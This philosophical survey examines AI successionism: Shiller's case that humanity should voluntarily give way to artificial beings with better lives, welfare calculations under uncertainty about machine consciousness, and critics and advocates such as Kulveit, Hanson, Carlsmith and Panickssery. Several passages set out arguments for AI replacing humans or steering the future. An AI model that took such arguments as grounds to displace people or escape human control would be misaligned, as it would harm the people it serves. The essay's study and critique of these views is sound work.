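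Someone might accept the ban on harming the future but reject the duty to improve it, arguing that a polluter makes the future worse, while someone who declines to make sacrifices merely allows it to be worse than it could have been. Shiller doubts this difference matters. He suspects it seems to matter because people confuse it with the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it, and neither of his principles refers to intentions.

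Critics might also say that we must not lower people's well-being but needn't raise it. This works for people who already exist. Because of the non-identity problem, however, we can raise or lower the well-being of hardly anyone in the far future. A duty not to harm future generations must then be a duty not to choose the worse-off population, and Shiller thinks that anyone who accepts this should also accept a duty to choose the better-off one. It doesn't help to say that we must not make history go worse than its present course, because that course depends on what we choose.

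Finally, Shiller points out that nearly every large policy will do some harm in the far future. If only the harms counted, we would have to reject almost all such policies. This shows that benefits count, but they could count less than harms. Someone who counted each harm twice could approve of many policies and still be much more reluctant than Shiller to take risks with the future.

### Artificial children

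Shiller compares his view with the principle of procreative beneficence, which the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001. Savulescu held that when parents can choose which child to have, they should pick one whose life they expect no other possible child's to surpass. He had medical choices about human reproduction in mind, and some critics liken the principle to eugenics. Shiller extends it to artificial children. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, he thinks it does not matter morally that the child is made of silicon and that nobody gave birth to it.

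Savulescu's principle would support most of the argument, but Shiller prefers his own because it covers every later generation. If artificial beings could maintain a utopia indefinitely, the benefits of replacement would keep accumulating long after the parents' choice. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, so he thinks using them to keep humans alive would mean fewer of these better lives.

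Under Shiller's proposal, nobody may force extinction on living people who don't want it, and nobody should commit suicide. Humanity could dwindle as each generation had fewer children than the last, or one generation could have only artificial children. The last humans would have one another and their artificial progeny for company, so Shiller sees no reason why they must despair. If they did, the Future Beneficence Principle might no longer support the plan, because the principle requires only comparatively small sacrifices.

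Shiller also leaves open whether replacement is an obligation. People may have a right to decide what kind of children to have, and he doesn't want to bar anyone from having human ones. He concludes that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do as a species. But with these limits, extinction would need almost universal agreement. If one per cent of people kept having enough children to replace themselves, humanity would survive, and he offers no justification for stopping them.

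In another footnote, he states a stronger thesis that he considers about as plausible. He says we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, because the resources could support artificial beings with excellent lives instead of wild animals with desperate ones. Readers who find this absurd have some reason to re-examine the premises, since much the same reasoning leads to both conclusions.

### Why not keep our flaws, or cure them?

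Some people think that imperfections make our lives better, because a life without obstacles or the risk of failure would be shallow. Shiller agrees that obstacles can be valuable but replies that designers could build them into artificial lives. They could make beings who die, who gamble, or who look for romantic love and usually fail because of neurotic insecurities. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had just the right amount of misery. We also don't act as if we believed that hardship improves life, since we don't teach our children to manage money badly so that becoming solvent later will mean more to them.

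Another objection is that medicine and genetics could perfect human beings instead. Shiller answers that designing a good mind from scratch is probably easier than repairing one that evolved, and that genes interact with their surroundings in ways that make human faults hard to remove. In 2017 he judged that artificial intelligence was advancing much faster than our ability to treat psychological problems, and that gap has surely widened since. Even perfect humans would need food and living space, so he expects artificial beings to get more out of the same resources. He also answers people who value humanity for its diversity, arguing that artificial populations could be more varied than ours.

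Shiller accepts that some readers will find his conclusion so unacceptable that they take it as evidence against his premises. He sees three natural ways for them to resist it. They could deny that anyone can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know someone had. They could say humans have a value nothing else could supply, although he thinks the obvious candidate, that undirected natural forces produced us, is an arbitrary thing to prize. Or they could hold that we owe very little to future generations.

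### A numerical example

The case for replacement depends heavily on how much we owe future generations. Suppose the same resources could support either 10 billion humans with a welfare of 60 each or 30 billion artificial beings with a welfare of 90 each, where a welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the one living it.

| View | Human future | Artificial future | Verdict |
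|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 600 billion units | 2,700 billion units | Replacement is better |
| Average | 60 per life | 90 per life | Replacement is better |
| Strict person-affecting | Worse for nobody | Worse for nobody, unless living people lose out | Neither is better, unless living people lose out |

The total and average views support the same conclusion here, but they would support different ones if the artificial lives were worth only 25 units each. The total would still rise, to 750 billion, while the average would fall, which is the sort of result Parfit found repugnant.

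On the strict person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist whatever we choose can make an outcome better or worse. Suppose that replacement would make 8 billion living people lose five units of welfare each, perhaps because they had hoped for human grandchildren, for a combined loss of 40 billion. On the total view, a gain of 2,100 billion units far outweighs this loss, but on the strict view only the loss counts, so replacement is worse.

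Few philosophers accept the strict view. As Shulman and Bostrom note, it implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They mention a milder alternative, which gives extra weight to people who already exist. In this example, replacement would be worse only if the losses of living people counted more than fifty times as much as the gains of future beings. So a moderate preference for existing people doesn't defeat Shiller's argument, unless those people would lose much more than five units each.

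### When nobody knows whether the machines are conscious

If welfare requires consciousness, the welfare score of 90 depends on the artificial beings being conscious. Suppose the chance of this is one half and unconscious machines have zero welfare. The expected total for the artificial future is then 1,350 billion units, still more than twice the human total. Replacement would have the higher expected total if the chance of consciousness were above about 22 per cent.

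But people could also wait. Suppose the totals above cover one century, there are ten centuries to come, and researchers will find out during the first whether the machines are conscious. The table gives total welfare over the ten centuries, in billions of units.

| Policy | If the machines are conscious | If they are not | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep humans throughout | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
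| Replace humans now, with no way back | 27,000 | 0 | 13,500 |
| Wait a century, then choose | 24,900 | 6,000 | 15,450 |
| Replace humans now, but bring them back if it was a mistake | 27,000 | 5,400 | 16,200 |

Waiting is better than irreversible replacement because replacing humanity by mistake could lose far more than waiting by mistake. If the machines are conscious, a century's delay loses 2,100 billion units. If they aren't, immediate replacement loses 600 billion units in every century that remains. If *p* is the probability that the machines are conscious and *N* is the number of centuries remaining, waiting is better when (1 − *p*) × 600*N* > *p* × 2,100, or *p* < *N*/(*N* + 3.5). With ten centuries left, people should replace themselves immediately only if they are at least 74 per cent sure that the machines are conscious. With a hundred centuries left, they should be about 97 per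 cent sure. The last row of the table shows that irreversibility is the problem, since it would be better to try replacement immediately if humanity could be restored.

Waiting is also justified only if researchers learn something in the meantime. If they learn nothing in a century, waiting yields 12,750 billion units, which is worse than replacing humans at once. A fallible test of consciousness would have to be right about 84 per cent of the time to justify the delay over a ten-century future, though a less accurate test would be enough if the future were longer.

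Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to think that we may never know whether artificial minds exist. If so, someone who compares only expected totals has no reason to wait. To reject replacement, they would have to give special weight to avoiding the worst outcome, a world of busy machines that feel nothing. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit appeals to this danger in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), warning that replacing humanity could destroy things we don't yet understand and possibly sacrifice all value permanently.

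### Super-beneficiaries

If the machines are conscious, a welfare of 90 may be far too low. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries, which turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency, are a version of the "utility monster" that the philosopher Robert Nozick used against utilitarianism. Nozick's monster gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose, so utilitarians seem obliged to let it consume everyone. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could come to resemble it. Some would allow more digital minds to exist, because software copies quickly and costs little to run. Others would let each mind get more well-being from its share of resources.

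Digital minds might have more welfare than humans in several ways. They might think thousands of times faster and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. They might also feel more intense pleasure. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal or sexual encounter matters so much. Designers of digital minds could correct this imbalance. Digital minds might also exceed us in achievements, friendships and moral virtue, which would make their lives better if welfare consists of such goods.

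These possibilities support Shiller's claim that artificial beings could have better lives, but they cast doubt on his picture of them. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, a being that wanted only that at least fourteen stars exist would produce welfare very efficiently. Some philosophers would exclude such a preference as unreasonable, but then they need a test for reasonable ones. Shulman and Bostrom also think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. If welfare rises more slowly than the resources needed to build a mind as minds get bigger, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the greatest total, and if it rises faster, a few giant minds would. Shiller's reasoning might therefore require creating beings much stranger than the wise and affectionate successors he describes.

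People also might not build the beings with the best lives. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition could push the wages of digital minds down to the cost of running them. Owners might constantly erase minds to make room for newer editions, so that enormous numbers of mature minds died young. Shiller's thesis applies only when the artificial lives are better, so he could consistently oppose replacement by such an underclass. He assumes that designers could easily leave out our vices, but this doesn't show that the market would reward them for doing so.

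Shulman and Bostrom don't conclude that humanity should disappear. They compare three policies:

- Humans get all the resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

For someone who wants to maximise total welfare, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. It may also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds are expected to create astronomical wealth. This is a powerful objection to replacement, since hardly anybody has to give up much. Shiller accepts that we could keep a token number of humans if a species is worth preserving.

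The compromise is much less attractive without the growth in wealth. In the example above, 0.01 per cent of the resources would support only a million humans. Total resources would have to grow ten-thousandfold for that share to support all 10 billion. The compromise is therefore reassuring for a civilisation that spreads through space, but much less so for one confined to the Earth.

### Are persons replaceable?

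In Shiller's argument, a population is replaceable if a better-off one can take its place. The philosopher Jeff McMahan examines the same idea for individuals in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (2025). He starts from Peter Singer's view that it can be permissible to painlessly kill an animal that isn't self-aware if someone creates another whose life will contain at least as much good as the first animal would have had in the rest of its life. Singer denied that this applies to persons, because persons want to go on living.

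The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why new people's satisfied desires couldn't make up for the frustrated desire of someone who had been killed. Singer answered that creating a desire is like taking on a debt, which satisfying the desire only cancels. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. McMahan objects that, on this view, satisfying desires could never make a life good. Singer therefore had to add that pleasure, love and knowledge are valuable whether or not anybody wants them. But if these goods can make up for all the frustrated desires in a new person's life, enough of them can also make up for one existing person's frustrated desire to live. Singer could avoid this conclusion by denying that anything makes up for frustrated desires, but then it would be wrong to have children at all.

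McMahan prefers a different explanation. The strength of someone's interest in a future good depends on the size of the good and on how closely their present mind is connected with the mind that will enjoy it. Adults are closely connected with their future selves and have much to look forward to, so they have a very strong interest in staying alive. McMahan thinks that reasons based on such interests are stronger than reasons to create a new individual who would enjoy the same goods. Newborn babies and simple animals have only a weak interest in their futures, and he accepts that some of them are replaceable.

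Even a very strong interest could be outweighed if killing one person made it possible to create a million others. McMahan therefore adds a moral constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. He doesn't think the constraint is absolute, but he expects that in practice it will never be permissible to replace a person.

This is a good reason to reject any plan to exterminate humans and replace them with happier machines, but Shiller rejects such plans too. If humanity dies out because people have fewer children, nobody kills anyone, and the humans who are never conceived have no interest in staying alive. McMahan also accepts part of what Shiller's argument needs, since he thinks there is a moral reason to create a well-off individual rather than nobody.

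McMahan's view of population size is more of a problem for Shiller. Parfit's medical programmes from the first section involve the same number of children either way, and McMahan warns that we can't infer much from such cases about choices that change how many individuals exist. Suppose we can either save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, or create someone who will live to 60. Either choice adds sixty years of life, but McMahan finds it hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons for each. Shiller's comparison with global warming may therefore support choosing a better-off population over a worse-off one of the same size, but give less support to choosing a larger one. In the numerical example, replacement would still raise average welfare, but most of the gain in total welfare comes from the extra 20 billion beings.

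### Advocates of succession today

Shiller wrote in an academic journal, but some prominent people in the technology industry have expressed similar views. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of speciesism, or giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Successionists often make this accusation. Shiller makes a version of it when he argues that our attachment to our own existence leads to the kind of bias people have in favour of their own sex or race.

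Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, compares artificial intelligence to children. Kulveit quotes him as saying that "we don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled". Parents guide their children and then let them become independent, and Sutton expects the same of AI. But parents can usually rely on their children to share many human feelings, and letting them grow up doesn't require everyone else to stop having children. The comparison is a better argument for giving conscious machines some freedom than for letting them replace us.

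Dan Faggella, who writes and speaks about AI, uses the term "worthy successor" for a being so capable and valuable that humans should be glad to let it determine the future. According to David Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), Faggella believes that humans are morally obliged to create a species better than themselves and then make way for it. The species would be superior because of its "potentia", which Shapiro understands as something like the spark of life. Shiller's argument is different because it depends on welfare, which a being with immense powers could lack. Faggella has said that the successor should be above man "as man is above rodents". Agar might recognise this claim about rank, but he took the prospect as a reason not to create such beings.

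Other arguments for replacement appeal to physics. Kulveit quotes Beff Jezos, a founder of the "effective accelerationism" movement, as saying that the universe tends towards futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. One aim of the movement is to speed this process up. Even if the physics is right, what the universe tends towards need not be good. A reader replying to the online essay *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* accepts that we should be very sceptical of any formula that gives the greatest value to a uniform cloud of gas. The reader still thinks a version of successionism could do without such formulas, for example by replacing every human with a copy of the AI model Claude 3 Opus. Defenders of that version would still have to explain why the copies are better than the people.

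Ginevra Davis makes a more ambitious argument in *The Silicon Man* (2026), an essay for the magazine Arena. Davis suggests that building superintelligence may be the purpose of the human species. Digital minds can copy and edit themselves, but the chips they run on are far too intricate to form by chance. Carbon compounds can begin to replicate without a designer, so carbon-based life had to come first and build the machines. Davis thinks this purpose is as grand as people expect the meaning of life to be, and also personal, because AI models learn from almost everything humans have written.

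Davis compares our purpose of building a superintelligence to a finch's beak having the purpose of cracking nuts. But finches have such beaks because earlier finches with similar beaks got more food and left more offspring. No superintelligence helped our ancestors to survive, so nothing comparable makes it our purpose to build one. Davis also cites Nozick's thought experiment in which humans discover that aliens bred them for food. Few of us would accept being food as the meaning of our lives, so Davis recognises that the superintelligence must also be good.

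Davis proposes a bet: if some things really matter, then goodness is part of the universe, and a silicon mind should be able to discover it; if nothing matters, we lose nothing by being replaced. Davis recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning about AI, believed something similar at 17. In 1996 he wrote that a superintelligence would be more likely than any human to discover what is truly right and to act on it. He later decided that the universe contains no such goodness, and came to expect that a superintelligence would pursue whatever goals its makers happened to give it.

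The bet is weak even if Yudkowsky's earlier view was right and goodness is real, because a machine might discover what is good and not care about it, as some intelligent people do. Davis's two alternatives also leave out the possibility that things matter because somebody cares about them. Sigal Samuel made this case in Vox in May 2026, arguing that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to humans. If Samuel is right, we could lose a great deal even though nothing matters independently of someone caring about it.

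Musk's position is less clear. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, and added that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. He repeated the prediction in April 2025 without the regret. In the October 2026 remark quoted in the first section, he described such an outcome as a success. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Torres quotes, found this terrifying. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk is still concerned about AI safety. His attitude changed over the three posts, but he gives no argument for replacement in any of them.

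### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit is more interested in why people believe successionism than in whether it is true. Many AI developers know the arguments that their work could be disastrous, and nearly everyone wants to think of themselves as good. Even people who don't expect a disaster may be sad at the thought of becoming obsolete. Kulveit predicts that ideas which relieve this discomfort will spread whether or not they are true. Successionism relieves it very effectively because it lets developers see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and believe that the future will be good. He also thinks its supporters can build it from familiar attitudes and ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to racism and the belief that progress is inevitable.

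This explanation is plausible, though Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to support it. If it is correct, the popularity of successionism among AI developers is poor evidence that successionism is true. We can still examine Shiller's premises without knowing why anyone likes his conclusion. One reader complained that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about the AI safety movement. Shiller himself attributes resistance to his thesis to our attachment to our own species. Since both sides can explain away their opponents' beliefs, such explanations do little to settle which side is right.

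In an appendix, Kulveit objects directly to replacement. He argues that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before deciding on any successor. He also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so in practice replacement would happen by force or trickery. This second objection is a serious one for anyone who hopes to build a successor without asking the rest of humanity. It doesn't refute Shiller's claim that people would do well to agree to replacement, but it makes it very unlikely that his conditions would ever be met.

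Torres thinks critics define their target too narrowly. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström and Samuel have both written about "AI successionism", a label Torres finds misleading because it leaves out people who want to become posthumans themselves. Torres cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that humans must merge with machines to survive and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading. Some people with such ambitions say ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans. Torres finds this totally implausible, because humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted.

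But people sometimes protect those who are of no use to them. Shulman and Bostrom mention the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family as minorities that many of us think it acceptable to preserve at some expense. They suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to protect humans and would pass this wish on to the minds they design. They think making such an arrangement last is a greater challenge than describing a future in which both groups do well.

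## The argument for keeping humanity even if something better is possible

The philosophers Bernard Williams, G. A. Cohen, Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick have each offered a reason to preserve humanity that doesn't depend on humans being happier or better behaved than the beings that might replace them.

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen explains why someone might look for a reason to keep humans in particular. Extinction would kill billions of people, but billions will also die, many of them horribly, if humanity survives. The difference seems to be that other people will then outlive them, which perhaps matters because there will be more happy lives. But artificial beings might have happy lives too, so anyone who wants to keep humans needs a different explanation.

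Two imaginary cases help test the explanations. *Replacement* follows Shiller's plan, in which humanity voluntarily dwindles and artificial beings with better lives take over. *Slow change* extends Brennan's scheme of moderately enhancing each generation to ten thousand years, by which time our descendants are no more like us than Shiller's machines would be. Anyone who condemns replacement but permits slow change has to explain why the route matters when the results are equally unlike us.

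### Loyalty to one's own species

When Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism, he borrowed a term from the debate over animals. Peter Singer used it in *Animal Liberation* (1975) and, according to *Science and Speciesism*, credited it to Ryder, another critic of how humans treat animals.

Williams answered the charge in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay that came out in 2006, after his death. His argument has three main steps:

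1. There is no cosmic point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to the universe.
2. Humans are important to us, and favouring them need not express anything more than that.
3. Loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already use, and it doesn't need support from some more basic reason.

If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are. Singer would rather appeal to characteristics such as rationality and self-awareness. Williams asks why these should matter if being human doesn't. Perhaps they matter because we value them, but we value being human as well. Or perhaps it is simply better for the world to contain rational beings, but that again assumes a cosmic ranking of beings. He would presumably make the same objection to the claim that it is simply better for the world to contain happier beings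 than us.

Williams's argument is too quick. As the course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out, humans who side with animals are also judging from a human point of view, and they can start from the belief that suffering is bad without supposing that the universe agrees. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but thinks Williams has no real argument against someone who values rationality and not humanity, beyond the point that this person's values have no firmer foundation than anyone else's. If Grau is right, Williams has shown that loyalty to humans is permissible, but not that everyone should feel it.

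A racist might claim the same permission. Williams replies that once racists had to justify themselves, few of them thought it was enough to mention someone's race, so they made false claims about intelligence or character. By contrast, "It's a human being" does seem to be enough, and we rarely back it up with facts about language or technology.

Julian Savulescu, whose principle of procreative beneficence Shiller extended to artificial children, thinks this difference is accidental, since racists could appeal to race without making excuses and humanists could make bad excuses, such as that humans have souls. According to *A Sensible Speciesism?*, he also complains that Williams overlooks how arbitrary species membership is. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, and that Williams admits the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't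 a prejudice. This is fair to Williams, but a racist who made no excuses would still be wrong, so something else must separate good loyalties from bad ones.

Williams argues more convincingly that a white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. With animals, that is the only question, because they can't ask for a justification or understand one. But an artificial mind or an enhanced person might well ask why they should take second place to a human. Savulescu argues that we would have duties to posthumans and radically enhanced people. If they can ask for a justification, they are closer to the victims of racism than to animals.

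Williams saw that beings who could answer back would raise a new kind of question, so he imagined benevolent, reasonable and fairly good-looking aliens arriving on Earth. They run peaceful societies much more successfully than we do, and have found that too much cultural independence is destabilising. They therefore propose to manage us, painlessly removing our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to an ethnic group that refuses to let another group absorb it. He knows that such loyalties have often come with lies and violence, but he writes that although there are "many things to loathe about human beings", their sense of ethical identity as a species isn't one of them.

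People who feel this loyalty have a reason to refuse replacement, even on Shiller's gentle terms. How strong the reason is remains unclear, and Grau deliberately leaves open when being human should count and how much. Slow change is harder to resist on these grounds because outsiders would never threaten the group. Parents in each generation would be loyal to their own slightly altered children, who would be loyal to theirs, though someone today might regret where this led.

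### Keeping what already exists

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even if something more valuable could replace it. He thinks we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not just for the amount of value in it. We can also value it because of its special relation to us. Someone who loves a medieval church wants that church to survive, and someone whose parents married there has a further reason to want this. Neither would agree to replace it with a slightly better building. If humanity is like the church, we still have a reason to preserve it even if our successors would be better off.

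This challenges Shiller's assumption that we should compare two populations only by how well their members live. But the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, makes clear that his bias is not absolute. In the numerical example from the last section, the artificial population had four and a half times the total welfare of the human one. Since the strength of the bias is unspecified, we can't use it to decide whether that is too much to give up.

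Other philosophers have explained why existing things might deserve this protection, and their explanations lead to different verdicts:

- Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals to the pain of losing things that have become part of our lives. This reason would fade during a voluntary replacement if the last humans grew attached to their artificial children and nobody was left to miss humanity.
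- Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, shows how someone who judges actions only by their results could explain many of Cohen's cases. They could say that a thing's history can give it final value, as with the wedding ring in the first section. A large enough gain in welfare could still outweigh this value. Slow change might preserve much of it, just as a cathedral keeps its history while masons replace the stones one by one.
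- *Warrants to conserve* (2021) defends the view that certain properties of a thing directly justify conserving it. We would then have to say which human properties these are, and slow change would become objectionable when it threatened them.

The last proposal avoids favouring things merely because they exist, which Cohen's conservatism risks doing. If posthumans had already replaced us, his view would give them a reason to preserve themselves, even if humans were the better alternative.

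In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) develop Cohen's remarks into a new argument against enhancement, but they don't think such arguments are powerful against many forms of it. This seems right, since a person whose memory is improved still exists and keeps most of what was valuable about them. Cohen also thinks we should accept some things as given, which applies more directly to slow change. This idea counts against parents redesigning their children, but not against changes that nobody plans.

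### Could artificial heirs carry on our projects?

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He then considers a world in which everyone has become infertile but nobody dies early, so if people despair, it must be because no strangers will be born after them. He expects people in such a world would lose interest in many activities. Cancer researchers might see little point in work that would take decades to produce a cure, and writing history or composing music might also come to seem futile. In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that our own survival matters less to us than we tend to suppose, and humanity's survival matters more.

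The argument supports keeping humans only if those who come after us have to be human. Some projects do require this, since a cure for cancer is useless to a machine. But a mathematician's work could go on if artificial minds cared about mathematics, and Shiller's successors would enjoy novels and beautiful theorems. Someone trying to keep a religion or a minority language alive needs heirs who will practise or speak it, whatever their bodies are made of. But if people suspected that their machine heirs were not conscious, they might despair as much as Scheffler's infertile population.

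Under slow change, every generation would have heirs who understood most of its projects, so this kind of despair would never have to arise. Distant descendants might have no use for anything we made, but we already know humanity will end some day, and few of us stop working because of it. Scheffler's argument therefore gives us much stronger reasons to care about the next few centuries than about the next million years. For someone whose life's work is music, machines that loved Mozart could be better heirs than biological descendants who found him unbearable.

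### The final value of humanity

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons to ensure that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity. If Frick's appeal to final value succeeds, it could explain why we should keep humans even when machines would be happier. It also doesn't require a huge population, since humanity would survive whether it had one billion members or ten billion.

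Many people think it is good to make existing people happier but neutral to create new happy people. This view makes it hard to explain why extinction through falling birth rates would be bad, because its main effect would be that happy people are never born. Humanity's final value could explain why it would be bad, without implying that everyone should have as many children as possible.

The economist and philosopher John Broome has an objection to neutrality, which Frick discusses. Suppose a policy injures some living people and also causes a million happy people to exist. If the new lives are neutral, the policy should be bad overall because of the injuries. But philosophers often define neutrality to mean that a world with the new lives is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a world without them. On that definition, adding the new lives can mean that the policy is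 no longer worse than doing nothing, despite the injuries. Broome calls this sort of neutrality "greedy". Appealing to humanity's final value doesn't remove the problem, which affects any view that treats new lives this way.

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, denies that it matters impersonally when humanity disappears. He accepts that we may reasonably want successors who will think about us and our work, much as we may want children, but he treats this as a personal and local concern that should give way if the successors would suffer terribly. A supporter of final value might reply that a curator who values a painting has good reason to stop it from burning tonight, even though it will eventually decay. This is a good answer to the claim that timing is irrelevant, though Lenman could say that the timing matters only to those who care about the painting. His account also leaves room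 for artificial heirs, because someone who only wanted to be remembered might be satisfied with a machine that remembered them.

Whether final value counts against replacement depends on what "humanity" means. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns suggests in *‘Humanity’* that most people, when pressed, seem to treat it as something like a corporate entity, independent of the individuals who make it up, rather than simply as all living humans. An orchestra can survive the loss of all its original players, and humanity might similarly survive slow change, perhaps even admitting artificial members. The value might instead lie in what humans do. Owen Clifton, in a paper Queen's University announced in 2025, considers whether the value of rational activity explains why extinction is bad. If it does, machines that reasoned as well as we do could presumably supply the same value.

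Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, thinks that views like Frick's will inevitably conflict with the welfare of future lives and can't plausibly resolve the conflict. In Shiller's case, an extra 2,100 billion units of welfare will outweigh the final value of humanity if that value is small. If it is enormous, we might have to keep humanity going through centuries of misery. Clifton notes that losing a dystopian future doesn't seem terrible in the way that losing a utopian one does. Frick's supporters could say that humanity is worth preserving only while people's lives are reasonably good, but they would still have to decide how much welfare to give up to preserve it. Fanciullo prefers to rely on the welfare of future lives alone, which would be a reason to prevent extinction but not to keep humans when happier beings could take their place.

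### Human descendants could be as alien as machines

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that humanity would change slowly even without AI. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he assumes that human cultures are very plastic, that they have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, a decade would bring as much change as five centuries do now. We might live to see descendants whose values were alien to ours and who had more power than us. Hanson thinks that people who fear AI are mostly afraid of the future in general, and he asks whether it can really matter so much if some descendants come from "metal and math".

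The third assumption is doubtful in a world without AI, because AI is the most likely cause of such a rapid acceleration. There may also be limits to how far human values can change. In Lantz's dialogue *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a woman called Katja tells Hanson that core values, such as experiencing happiness, haven't changed much, and suggests that our biology may hold them in place. Hanson replies that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with us.

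He goes further in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), claiming that AIs are literally our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us shape our behaviour and our descendants' behaviour, including culture, so AIs carry our genes if we give them our laughter, friendship, law and liberty and they pass these on. He compares people who fear AIs to someone who would forbid anyone to leave the Earth because space-dwellers might eventually dominate those who stayed behind. He adds that natural selection favours creatures that put their descendants first, even descendants who differ greatly from them.

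But natural selection also favoured the vices that Shiller wants to leave out of our successors, so we can't infer what we should do from what it favours. Hanson's definition of a gene is also so broad that a pupil who picks up a teacher's sense of humour is partly the teacher's descendant. And an AI could write warmly about friendship without valuing it.

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Hanson's charge that people who worry about AI are "othering" it, or treating it as a hostile outsider. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the argument, people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or create a worthless future. Hanson thinks both expectations are false, so the extra fear must be prejudice. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't supported this argument well enough. AIs that fit into the human economy might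 still lack human values, and laws that protect humans might not hold once AIs had most of the hard power. Carlsmith adds that some differences are good reasons for fear, for example if a neighbour likes to murder people.

Carlsmith takes the claim about human descendants more seriously, but he thinks that if their values would horrify us even after careful reflection, we have a reason to exert more control over the future rather than relax about AI. Hanson answers that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't stop us from departing from their values. Carlsmith objects that almost any being would be glad of its own values. Even creatures who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented them from having that aim.

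Carlsmith thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made us more like them. If we could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. Hanson can't easily take comfort in this, because he denies that reason has much influenced how values change. Carlsmith remains uneasy about anyone trying to control the values of future people.

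His question is more useful than counting similarities for judging slow change. Descendants who look nothing like us might still have values we would endorse if we understood them, and descendants with ordinary human bodies might have values we would find appalling however long we thought about them.

### A plain preference for one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), the AI researcher Nina Panickssery says she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She doesn't try to prove that humans have a special value, and she agrees that it would be hard to justify a theory on which only biological humans matter.

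Panickssery would reject replacement but accept very gradual change, provided that each generation comes from the last and endorses it. She compares such change to our evolution from apes, and contrasts it with a case in which chimps raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and took over the planet. She also thinks the people along the way matter for their own sake, not just as a means of producing the final generation. She might therefore accept a computer simulation that sped up her family's evolution, but only if it gave everyone in between an equally real life.

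One reader replied that people also have a hardwired urge to hurt their opponents, and that he works hard to suppress his. Another answered that we can give up urges that sabotage our other aims and keep those that don't. The first reader thought a preference for humans conflicts with his other aims, because he wants joy and diversity of thought in every form. He could imagine loving an artificial successor as people love their grandchildren, but would want to meet it first.

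Panickssery's view doesn't require a property that all humans have and no machine could share. However, it gives people without her preference no reason to keep humanity, and she admits it would be strange to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. She expects most people to want their descendants to exist. But a reader warned that humans might eventually regard having an unenhanced child as abuse. People who shared Panickssery's preference could then lose the freedom to act on it, even in a society that did what most of its members wanted.

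### Changing slowly because we might be wrong

The last section's case for waiting rested on uncertainty about consciousness. Some people who hope for a posthuman future want to approach it very slowly for a broader reason. They think we don't yet know what makes us valuable, so even conscious machines might lack something important that nobody has thought of. On this view, people should keep control until they know more about both ethics and consciousness, even if that takes thousands of years or longer.

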